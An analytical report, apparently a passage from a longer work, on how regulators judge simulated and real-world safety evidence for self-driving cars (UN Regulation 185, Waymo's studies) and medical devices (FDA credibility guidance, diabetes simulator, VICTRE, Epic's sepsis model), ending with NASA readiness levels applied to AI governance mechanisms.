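Driver assistance systems can rely on a human driver to take over. For cars that drive themselves, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two parallel sets of rules in June 2026, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that each country can choose to adopt.

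China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US were among those that passed the global regulation by consensus on 24 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) told member countries on 30 July that Regulation 185 would count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of them objected.

Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but neither sets a numerical crash rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft global regulation, quotes some of the requirements, including that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The manufacturer has to turn these requirements into specific claims and support those claims in a safety case.

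The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and road tests together. Simulation tools must meet credibility criteria, and an amendment in June also requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London calls simulation an essential pillar of the safety case. London works for rFpro, a simulator company, but the rules support this reading. They also stop manufacturers from relying on simulation alone.

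Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main provisions on *coverage*, the degree to which the tests represent the situations the car will meet. The manufacturer must cover normal driving, critical situations that need prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor. It must also explain how it chose the scenarios, how it measured coverage and what target it set. Assessors then check whether the combined results from simulation, track and road are enough to support the safety case.

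Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, concludes that "miles driven is not evidence". This conclusion goes further than the provisions it quotes, which include real-world testing in the required evidence. A better reading is that a mileage total isn't enough without an account of what happened during those miles.

Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of traffic situations. A manufacturer could cover 100% of its own list and still miss some. In proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission suggests looking at the operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and compliance with traffic rules, but acknowledges that none of these alone can robustly document coverage.

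Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests. Another Commission proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let them do this in simulation, provided the tests stay within what the toolchain can handle. The tests could include conditions the car was not designed for, to check that it responds safely. If assessors use the manufacturer's simulator, though, they can detect a misreported result but not an error that the simulator makes every time.

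After approval, manufacturers must monitor their cars, report safety-related events to the authorities and use what they learn to update their list of hazards. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a researcher who helped develop the rules, says that this continuous learning and the safety case depart from traditional vehicle regulation.

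Monitoring can also use near misses, which are much more common than crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of human driving (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. This makes it a promising early warning. But regulators would also need to know whether a fleet with fewer near misses has fewer crashes, and data on human drivers can't show that for self-driving software.

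According to the same list of documents, the next phase includes further work on the credibility of testing. Japan has also raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Engineers can struggle to reproduce such a system's behaviour or trace the cause of an accident, so they may not learn from a simulated failure what to fix.

### Waymo's simulated crashes

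Waymo has published more evidence than any other robotaxi company, and its early studies relied heavily on simulation. In 2020 it reported on 6.1 million miles of automated driving in Arizona, most of it with a safety driver. It counted 47 contacts with other vehicles, people or objects. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred in simulations of what would have followed if the safety driver had not taken over.

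Simulating what would have happened without the human intervention was a sensible way to avoid hiding failures, but the result still depended on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

In 2021 Waymo researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that took place in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, excluding crashes in conditions where Waymo's cars didn't operate. They then ran 91 simulations in which Waymo's software replaced either the driver who started the crash or the driver who had to respond.

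| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three cases with no change, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo car from behind.

The second row is a better test of skill than the first, where the software got a perfect score. People who start fatal crashes are often speeding, drunk or running a red light, so software that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will avoid many of those crashes almost by design. In the second row, the software had to respond to someone else's mistake.

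Neither row shows how many lives the software would save overall. Waymo started with crashes that humans had, so the simulations could show which of those the software would prevent, but not which new ones it would cause. A system that avoided all 72 crashes and caused 100 new ones would get the same score as one that avoided all 72 and caused none. To find new crashes, the researchers would also need to simulate the millions of trips that people in Chandler completed safely.

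In a 2022 follow-up, Waymo compared its software with a more demanding benchmark, a model it built of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the developing conflict. Waymo put each in the responding role in reconstructed fatal crashes. The model driver prevented 62.5% of the collisions and the software prevented 75%, so an attentive, unimpaired driver could have matched much of the software's advantage over the real drivers.

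### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo can now rely much more on evidence from the road. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of its driverless cars and human drivers up to January 2025 in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that US regulators require, and its mileage from the company. They calculated human crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same areas.

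Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with reported injuries, with airbag deployments and with suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and crashes with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less frequent. Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied.

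The road evidence is much stronger than the Chandler simulations because it includes crashes that the software caused as well as those it avoided. It also covers real pedestrians, weather and sensor faults, including any that nobody thought to model.

The evidence gets weaker as the harm gets rarer. The study estimates 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, but this is based on very few events. In a hypothetical case, if a fleet had 2 serious crashes where human crash rates predicted 10, the best estimate would be an 80% reduction. But 2 crashes are compatible with a long-run average of about 0.24 to 7.2, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 28% to 98%.

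For deaths, 56.7 million miles is far too few. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause an average of 0.62 deaths over that distance. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 54% chance of having none:

$$e^{-0.62} \approx 54\%$$

By September 2025 Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, but even that is less than half of the 275 million.

The study also combines many software releases, so it supports a newer one only if updates don't make the software worse.

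### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In September 2025, somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 similar violations in the school year that began in August.

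Waymo updated its software in November, but the district reported further violations afterward. In December the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, which meant changing their software. Nobody had reported an injury.

Pre-release testing had not shown whether the cars would stop for school buses in all the situations they would meet. School buses are a familiar hazard that any list of scenarios could include, but a single scenario would not cover all those situations. According to Waymo, the car in Atlanta was leaving a driveway that the bus partly blocked, and the bus's lights and stop sign weren't visible from there. Software could pass every simulated test with the bus in full view and still fail in that driveway.

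Engineers can replay known incidents to verify that new software handles them. The violations after the update show that passing these replays doesn't guarantee correct behaviour in new encounters with buses.

Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed that its cars were failing to stop for school buses, because driving past a bus without hitting anyone does not raise the injury rate. The low injury rate and the violations are both real, but they bear on different safety claims. The cars can injure fewer people than human drivers do even though they do not always stop for school buses.

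### The dispute over simulated miles

By 2020 Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation. Companies often publish such totals, but critics object that simulated miles are not all equally useful as evidence. A simulated mile could involve an empty road or a pedestrian stepping out at night, and the company chooses the mix.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a prominent critic of the industry's safety claims, argues that much of the danger may come from surprises that are each very rare, which developers can't simulate because they don't know about them.

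Two hypothetical fleets each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first faces only 10 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once every 10 million miles. After 100 million miles, its developers have seen each kind about 10 times and can add them all to the simulator. The second fleet faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once every 100 billion miles. After 100 million miles, its developers have seen about 100 surprises, nearly all different, and fixing every one would still leave 99.9% of the danger.

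Nobody knows which of the two fleets is more like a real one. If real fleets resemble the first, simulation gets steadily more complete as developers add the situations they find on the road. If they resemble the second, a car needs a general ability to handle strange situations, and a library of known ones is a poor test of that ability.

Developers reply that collecting road miles alone is too slow, and that human drivers would keep causing crashes while they waited for enough. Developers can also use simulation to learn much more from each real event. They can turn one near miss into thousands of variations and use importance sampling to concentrate the runs on the most dangerous ones.

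In *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (2018), Koopman and Michael Wagner agree that road testing alone is impractical. They argue that developers should use physical tests to check the assumptions behind the simulations, and not just to repeat a sample of simulated results. For example, a track test with a walking dummy could match a simulation perfectly without checking the simulator's assumption that pedestrians never lie down in the road. Road testers would do better to watch for pedestrians who behave in ways the simulator doesn't allow.

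This seems right, and it means road miles are useful long before there are enough of them to prove a low death rate. Autonomous Vehicle International likewise reports that virtual testing needs a continuous supply of real-world data to check that operating conditions haven't changed.

Critics also object that companies choose the human benchmark. An average human crash rate includes drunk and exhausted drivers and older cars without automatic braking. A robotaxi could beat that average and still crash more often than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The UN rules require a system to be as safe as a "competent and careful" driver, so beating the average isn't enough to meet them.

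Waymo's 2022 comparison with an always-attentive driver addresses this objection, but only in simulation. On the road, nobody records which drivers were attentive during the miles when nothing happened, so researchers can't easily calculate a crash rate for careful drivers alone. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re have also compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, the cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, although Waymo itself supplied the mileage.

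The objection about benchmarks is strongest when a company doesn't publish the underlying data. Waymo publishes its mileage and crash data, so outsiders can repeat the comparison with their own benchmark. They can't do the same for its simulated miles because they don't have the simulator, the scenarios or the driving software.

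## Virtual trials and clinical evidence for medical devices

A car company can collect evidence on every ordinary drive, but a device maker needs patients, who have to consent and may come to harm. Device makers therefore have strong reasons to run virtual trials (also called *in silico* trials), which test a device on computer models of patients. They also have to persuade a regulator that the results are credible, and in November 2023 the FDA published guidance on how to do this.

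### The FDA's nine steps

The guidance builds on V&V 40, the 2018 engineering standard for models of medical devices. Both are about a model's credibility, meaning how far the evidence justifies trusting its predictions. The guidance has nine steps, as Pathmanathan explained to manufacturers.

In the first three steps, the manufacturer states the question of interest, describes the context of use, and rates the model risk based on how much the simulation influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. This rating determines how much evidence is needed to support the simulation.

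*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* shows how the same model can have more or less influence on a decision. In one case, a manufacturer modifies a plate and relies on simulation alone, having validated the model with bench tests of the old design. In the other, it also tests the new plates physically, and the decision rests mainly on those tests. The simulation has more influence in the first case, so it needs stronger support.

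The manufacturer assesses the consequence independently of the model. It assumes that it has answered the question wrongly, for whatever reason, and considers how likely and how serious the resulting harm would be. The severity can range from inconvenience to death.

The next three steps are planning. The manufacturer first chooses from eight kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | What it shows |
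|---|---|
| Code verification | The software solves the model's equations correctly |
| Calibration | The model fits the data that engineers used to tune it |
| Bench validation | Predictions match laboratory tests |
| In vivo validation | Predictions match data from animals or patients |
| Population-based validation | Results for a group of virtual patients match those for a real group |
| Emergent behaviour | The model reproduces a known effect that nobody built into it |
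| Plausibility | The equations and assumptions are reasonable |
| Calculation checks under the conditions of use | Numerical error and uncertain inputs don't undermine the result |

The FDA recommends code verification, an estimate of numerical error, and either validation or other evidence that the model can reproduce reality. Calibration can count towards this other evidence, even though a model with many adjustable settings may fit the data used to tune it and still fail on new data.

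The manufacturer then decides how rigorous each piece of evidence should be. For a bench test, it might use one sample, several samples, or enough for a proper statistical comparison. V&V 40 lists 23 factors of this kind, and a higher model risk calls for more rigour. In the sixth step, the manufacturer explains why the planned evidence would be enough, preferably to the FDA before starting the work. Explaining this in advance makes it harder to lower the standard after seeing the results.

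In the last three steps, the manufacturer carries out the plan, judges whether the results are good enough, and writes a report. It may argue that a model that missed one of its goals is still adequate. Neither document turns the evidence into a credibility score. Brent Craven, an FDA adviser who answered questions after Pathmanathan's talk, said that "at the end of the day, it's often a justification". As with the UN's vehicle rules, the manufacturer proposes the standard of accuracy, and the FDA's reviewers decide case by case whether to accept it.

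Finn Donaldson, who leads a review team, told a listener that simulation could in theory be the only evidence for a class III device, the FDA's highest risk category. He said this would be hard because influence and consequence would both be at or near their maximum, and he thought a mixture of real and simulated patients would be easier to justify.

### Models that the guidance leaves out

The guidance covers only models based on first principles, such as the physics of metal under stress or the chemistry of insulin. It excludes standalone statistical and machine-learning models. If a model combines both kinds, Pathmanathan advises separating them as far as possible and applying the guidance only to the first-principles part.

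Engineers have some grounds for trusting the equations for stress in metal when they apply them to a plate that nobody has made yet, because those equations have passed many tests on other objects. A statistical model has learned patterns from a particular dataset and may have no such support outside it, which is a good reason to treat the two kinds of model differently.

Because of this exclusion, a company that generates synthetic chest X-rays with a neural network can't show that the images are credible just by following the nine steps. The same is true of the payment gate's designers, whose requests come from a script or a language model. They could still use the questions about influence and consequence, but the guidance doesn't specify what evidence would validate their generator.

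Physical models often lack good evidence too. FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* reports that many established or proposed models have not been rigorously evaluated, and that good data on living patients are scarce.

### Synthetic data for testing AI devices

The FDA has published little about how far synthetic data can replace patient data in tests of AI devices. It issued draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025, and MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the agency still planned to finalise it. The head of the FDA's device centre reportedly told a conference that developers must train algorithms on data that reflect the people who will use the device. Edward Margerrison, who directs the agency's device laboratories, has been more encouraging about synthetic data. According to Citeline's *Synthetic Data Has A Future As A Regulatory Science Tool*, he said it can improve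 the quantity and quality of datasets and may eventually join the FDA's catalogue of vetted tools.

The most detailed statement is an FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices, published in August 2026. It suggests assessing these devices somewhat the way doctors are assessed, with standard tests followed by observation in practice. The developer would first run benchmarks on the finished product, not just on the language model inside it, and then seek "clinical confirmation" that the device works as intended.

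Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists five ways to get this confirmation, from least to most demanding:

- running the device on records of real patients
- running it in a clinic while hiding its output from the staff
- having it deal with trained actors who play patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- conducting a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients from the start

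Synthetic data appear in the first of these, where a developer could add invented cases to the test if real ones were scarce. The test would still include real patients.

The paper also acknowledges that benchmarks "may not fully establish" how a device will perform in clinical use. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that benchmarks may miss problems with users, workflow or the patient population. In the Oxford study of medical chatbots, for example, real users did much worse than simulated ones.

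The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this and argues that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. It does, but only after patients have been exposed, so the trade makes most sense where a wrong output does little harm. Lenz doubts that much will change, because the FDA has made similar offers before and been reluctant to follow through.

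None of this binds anyone yet. The document is not even draft guidance, and comments closed in October 2026.

### The diabetes simulator

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas automates their treatment. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to seizures, coma or death.

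Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built a simulator to test these algorithms. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its 300 virtual patients, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children. Each patient is a set of values for the 26 adjustable parameters in a model of how the body handles glucose and insulin. The simulator also reproduces the sensor's errors and the delay before injected insulin reaches the blood. It can simulate a full day of treatment in under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*.

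In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing these algorithms. Three months later, the agency let researchers start a human trial with simulation as the only evidence that their algorithm was safe and effective enough to try. The University of Virginia said this cut development time from several years to six months.

The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials, but not for trials in people. Kovatchev and colleagues called simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". Animal trials were not a very good stand-in for human trials. An animal trial might involve a handful of animals, while the simulator covered a wide range of human metabolisms and let researchers test extreme situations.

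The human trials proved essential because they showed that the simulator had underestimated how often patients would have hypoglycaemia, the most dangerous side effect of the treatment it was used to test. The simulator had passed several comparisons with real data, including one with adults in whom researchers had deliberately induced moderate hypoglycaemia. But *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that patients using automated systems had hypoglycaemia much more often than the virtual patients did.

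Its developers revised it in 2013. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, they changed how insulin acts when glucose is low and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The new version matched the frequency of hypoglycaemia in 24 patients, who each ate two meals on two occasions, for 96 meals in total. This was a real improvement, but 24 people is a small sample. If one patient in 50 reacts to insulin in a way the model doesn't capture, there is a 62% chance that a group of 24 includes no such patient:

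$$0.98^{24} \approx 62\%$$

The simulator had other gaps. Until a 2017 version, a virtual patient who ate the same meal at breakfast and at dinner had the same glucose response, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. Real patients' sensitivity to insulin changes during the day. Kovatchev and colleagues knew this in 2009, but left it out because nobody had measured the effect well enough to model it. The simulator also omitted exercise, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, so other researchers used data from 20 patients to build a simulator that included exercise.

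### The VICTRE breast-imaging trial

In VICTRE (the Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation), FDA researchers repeated a human trial in simulation. The trial compared two ways of imaging the breast. Digital mammography takes flat X-ray images, while digital breast tomosynthesis combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. Siemens had run the human trial with 326 women to support its application for FDA approval. The human trial took about four years, involved 31 radiologists, and exposed each woman to X-rays from both methods.

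In *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) generated 2,986 virtual patients by randomly placing fat, glands, ducts and blood vessels inside a breast of a chosen size and density. They inserted lesions in about two-thirds of the patients. Some were solid masses and others were microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer. A physical model of the Siemens machine then traced X-rays through each compressed breast, and 30 computer "readers" classified images by whether they contained a lesion.

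The main result was the difference in AUC between the methods. AUC is the probability that a reader scores a randomly chosen image with a lesion higher than a randomly chosen image without one.

| Result | VICTRE | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, mammography | 0.901 | 0.818 |
| AUC, tomosynthesis | 0.960 | 0.861 |
| Gain from tomosynthesis, all lesions | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| Gain, masses | 0.090 | 0.065 |
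| Gain, microcalcifications | 0.027 | −0.047 |

Both trials favoured tomosynthesis overall, and the gains were similar. Badano and colleagues conclude that the FDA would probably have made a similar decision about this machine with the simulated evidence. They had adjusted the lesions beforehand so that mammography performed about as well as published studies suggested, so mammography's simulated score was partly set in advance. But they did not look at the results for tomosynthesis while building the models, so the gain was a fair test of the models.

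Agreement with the human trial was not a very demanding test, because the trial was too small to measure the gain from tomosynthesis precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.08, so almost any modest simulated gain would have fallen within it.

The trials disagreed about microcalcifications. Tomosynthesis was better at detecting them in the simulation and appeared worse in the human trial. Badano and colleagues describe the results as consistent because both trials found a larger gain for masses than for microcalcifications. But dividing the gap between the two results by its standard error gives:

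$$\frac{0.027-(-0.047)}{\sqrt{0.004^2+0.032^2}} \approx 2.3$$

Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. That isn't conclusive, because there were several comparisons and the human trial included just 29 calcified lesions. But the simulation left out patient movement, which could explain the gap. Real patients move slightly, and this can blur a speck less than a fifth of a millimetre wide.

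VICTRE's readers were given the exact location and shape to look for, as *In silico imaging clinical trials* explains, while a radiologist has to search the whole image. All the masses had the same shape, and the simulation left out two kinds of lesion that made up 15% of the lesions in the human trial. Neither trial measured whether tomosynthesis saves lives. A separate trial with more than 100,000 patients is comparing the two methods in screening.

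VICTRE therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that physical simulation can predict which of two imaging methods makes certain lesions easier to detect. The result is still useful, and the simulation took 1.75 years and about a third of the human trial's resources. Badano and colleagues present the method as a way to complement human trials and make them smaller, not to replace them.

### Epic's sepsis model

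The diabetes simulator and VICTRE each had a human trial that could expose their mistakes, but hospitals can adopt AI software that has had no such check. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA regulates only a subset of AI applications in health care as medical devices.

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it without FDA authorisation. Epic had developed the model using data from about 405,000 real patient encounters at three health systems and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

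In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It covered 38,455 hospital stays at their own institution, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was only 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

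Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as the company advised customers to do. This is a reasonable point about how the model could perform, but it also means that a hospital could not know from Epic's published figures what to expect before tuning.

A 2024 study, also from Michigan, helps explain how such a model can look better than it is. When researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and a prediction made after a doctor has started to investigate is not much help, even if it is accurate.

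In 2022, Epic released a revised model with a different definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. The figures above are for the original version, so they don't show how well the revised one works.

Epic used real data, so this was not a failure of simulation. But the records came from other hospitals, and a model can learn habits of ordering tests or recording symptoms that differ between hospitals. Synthetic records based on the same three health systems would probably have reproduced those habits, so a developer who tested on synthetic records could have been just as overconfident.

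### Authorisation by similarity

The FDA reviews AI software that counts as a medical device. Its list of authorised AI-enabled devices grew from 950 in August 2024 to more than 1,250 by July 2025, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). Nearly all of them reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

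The new device must have the same intended use as the older one. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer must provide evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the older one. This evidence often comes from the laboratory or stored patient data, and most applications don't include a clinical trial.

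This shows that the new device compares well with the old one on the tests the FDA reviewed, but not that either device improves patients' health. If the old device was also allowed on the market because it was similar to an earlier one, perhaps nobody has directly tested either device for that benefit.

Small differences can also add up. Suppose each new version of a device that detects strokes is allowed to miss up to two percentage points more cases than the version before it. After five new versions, each "equivalent" to the last, the newest could miss ten points more than the original. Researchers traced one metal hip implant, which its maker recalled in 2010, back through more than 90 earlier devices over five decades.

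The route still makes sense for many products. For example, a slightly modified thermometer doesn't need a new clinical trial, and requiring one would delay a useful improvement. The case for the route is weaker for AI, because two programs with the same purpose and similar average accuracy can make mistakes on different patients.

### Missing validation and early recalls

In a 2024 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 authorisations of AI medical devices and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them (43%). Only 22 of the devices had been tested in a randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients by chance to treatment with or without the device.

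Some manufacturers had tested their devices on computer-generated images or on scans of artificial objects. The researchers did not count these tests as clinical validation because the images did not come from patients.

The 43% figure refers to published data. The FDA may have seen evidence that the public hasn't, so the study doesn't show that 226 devices went untested. But a hospital can't use unpublished evidence to judge whether one of these devices would work for its patients.

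A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* found that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices without clinical validation.

One would expect this if clinical testing catches faults before a device goes on sale, but the study can't show that the missing tests caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. This could be because they rush products to market, or because their devices have more users, who find more faults. Some recalls may also have had nothing to do with the AI. The early timing of the recalls is more informative, because it suggests that ordinary use quickly revealed problems the review had missed.

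### What virtual patients can replace

Supporters of virtual trials can point to questions that human trials answer badly or not at all. Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, review eight examples. One concerns metal implants, which can heat up in an MRI scanner and burn the surrounding tissue. Scanning patients to find out which implants burn them would be unethical, so engineers place a model of the implant in 15 detailed models of the human body, made with data from 12 people. They can check the implant model by heating a real implant in gel.

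Another example is a pacemaker small enough to fit entirely inside the heart, where four hooks hold it in place. The hooks could take years to break from fatigue, so a trial of ordinary length might not reveal the problem. The manufacturer, Medtronic, estimated the risk of breakage by combining laboratory data with 50 million simulated patients.

Virtual trials can also reproduce unexpected clinical results. Researchers used more than 11,000 simple heart models to compare how well two implanted defibrillators distinguish between types of abnormal rhythm. The result matched that of a real trial, whose outcome was the opposite of what its organisers expected. The match would be more convincing if the researchers had published their prediction before anyone knew the real trial's result.

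Critics object that virtual patients contain only the biology that researchers already understand, and that simulations leave out much of what happens in a clinic. The diabetes simulator supports the first objection, and VICTRE supports the second. Pathmanathan and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, further support both by writing that virtual patients commonly vary less than real ones, so a virtual trial may not include the unusual patients who are most likely to come to harm.

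Pathmanathan and colleagues found no example of researchers validating two components that many virtual trials need. One is the model of the clinician who uses the device. The other converts a physical result, such as stress in a metal part, into an outcome that matters to patients, such as a further operation. Errors in these components could make a virtual trial wrong about patients even if its physics is excellent. Even if the overall result matches a human trial, errors may have cancelled out, giving the "right answer for the wrong reason". They therefore recommend validating each component as well as the final result.

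A compromise is to combine real and virtual patients in one trial. In one method, the number of virtual patients counted depends on how closely the simulation agrees with the real results. If the two disagree completely, no virtual patients are counted. The method also treats a simulation that predicts too many failures differently from one that predicts too few, because predicting too many is safer.

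This could shorten a trial considerably, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. Suppose 300 real patients have no failures and the simulation also predicts none, so the trial counts 300 virtual patients as real. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.5% instead of 1%. But as with the payment gate, simulated cases can't reveal failures whose causes are missing from the model. The 0.5% bound is justified only if the manufacturer has separate evidence that the model includes those causes.

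Virtual trials are most convincing when well-tested physics determines the answer, such as how much an implant heats up or a plate bends. They are also useful for deciding whether a device is safe enough to try on a few closely supervised patients, as the FDA did with the diabetes simulator. They are much less convincing as the last test before general use, when the result also depends on unfamiliar biology and on how doctors and patients use the device.

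## Readiness levels and real trials of AI governance mechanisms

Most AI governance mechanisms have no record comparable to the road miles or patient data that regulators can ask for with cars and medical devices. People therefore often describe a mechanism's progress with a readiness level, a rank on a scale of technological maturity. NASA introduced the best-known scale in the 1980s with seven levels and later expanded it to nine.

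### NASA's nine levels

In shortened form, these are the definitions in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*:

| Level | What engineers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | They have observed the basic principles and published the research |
| 2 | They have worked out an application; for software, they have coded the basic principles and run experiments with synthetic data |
| 3 | Analysis, laboratory work and simulation support the critical functions |
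| 4 | The main components work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | The components work together in a relevant environment |
| 6 | A prototype works on full-scale, realistic problems |
| 7 | A prototype with all key functions works in the operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests and demonstrations |
| 9 | The finished system has worked in actual use |

Levels 4 to 7 depend largely on where the trial takes place. In a laboratory, engineers assemble a rough version of the parts and check that the results agree with their predictions. A relevant environment reproduces the conditions that matter most for the technology. For a satellite part, that might be a vacuum chamber with the temperature swings of orbit. The operational environment is where the technology will be used, on the ground, in the air or in space.

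For the payment gate, the laboratory is a developer's computer running the script. A relevant environment would be a copy of the company's payment system, with realistic requests, bank delays and a clerk at the approval desk. The operational environment is the live payment system.

The definition of level 6 varies between versions of the readiness scale. In NASA's table, the heading for level 6 includes "operational environment", but the hardware description beside it specifies a relevant environment. In the version printed in the US National Academies' *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels*, level 6 requires a relevant environment and level 7 an operational one. A claim that a mechanism has reached level 6 is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker says which definition applies.

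Software can also reach a high readiness level partly through simulation. At level 8, NASA asks for all of the software's functions to work in "simulated operational scenarios".

### What the number leaves out

According to NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its systems engineering handbook, a readiness level is basically a description of a technology's "performance history". It doesn't specify a harm, a failure rate or a degree of confidence, so a high level doesn't establish that a technology is safe, though people often take it to mean that.

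The payment gate has run for a month in the live payment system. If its developers have also finished debugging and documenting it, they could argue that it has reached level 9. But no request that month exceeded $10,000, so the gate has never blocked a real payment.

A system can still have a large risk of failure after a long record of hard use. The space shuttle *Columbia* had completed 27 missions before it broke up in 2003. By the rule of three, 27 missions without a loss rule out only loss rates above about 11%.

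A single number for a whole system can also hide its weakest part. To prevent this, NASA requires a system to take the level of its lowest-rated part. The system's level may be lower still if engineers have never run the parts together. If the company added tamper-proof storage for the gate's log, and that storage existed only as a design, the gate would drop to level 2, whatever its record in live use.

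This is a good rule, but people who quote a readiness level don't always follow it. It also covers only the parts that someone has listed. For example, the gate has no check for split payments, and because a missing check has no readiness level, it can't lower the system's level.

"Relevant environment" is harder to apply. NASA acknowledges that what is relevant varies between applications and that assessors have to make judgement calls. For a spacecraft, they can at least list the main conditions, such as radiation, in advance. Unlike radiation, the people whom a governance mechanism restricts may look for gaps in it, so a trial with willing users can leave out the condition that matters most.

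Another NASA rule suggests how to handle this. When engineers move a proven system into a new environment, its level drops to 5, at least initially, and can return to 6 or 7 if analysis shows that the new environment is close enough to the old one. NASA wrote the rule for equipment that moves between missions, but it makes sense for governance too. A mechanism that has worked for years among customers with no reason to cheat would go back to level 5 when a regulator starts using it on people who have a reason to. For example, the performance counters in Nvidia's H100 have a long record as debugging tools, but that record is weak evidence about how they would work for metering a developer who wants to under-report.

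### A common language for investment

Readiness levels are more useful for planning projects, which is what NASA designed them for. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, which audits US government spending, reports that immature technologies have caused delays and cost increases. A manager who knows that one essential part is at level 2 can allow more time and money for it, or choose another design.

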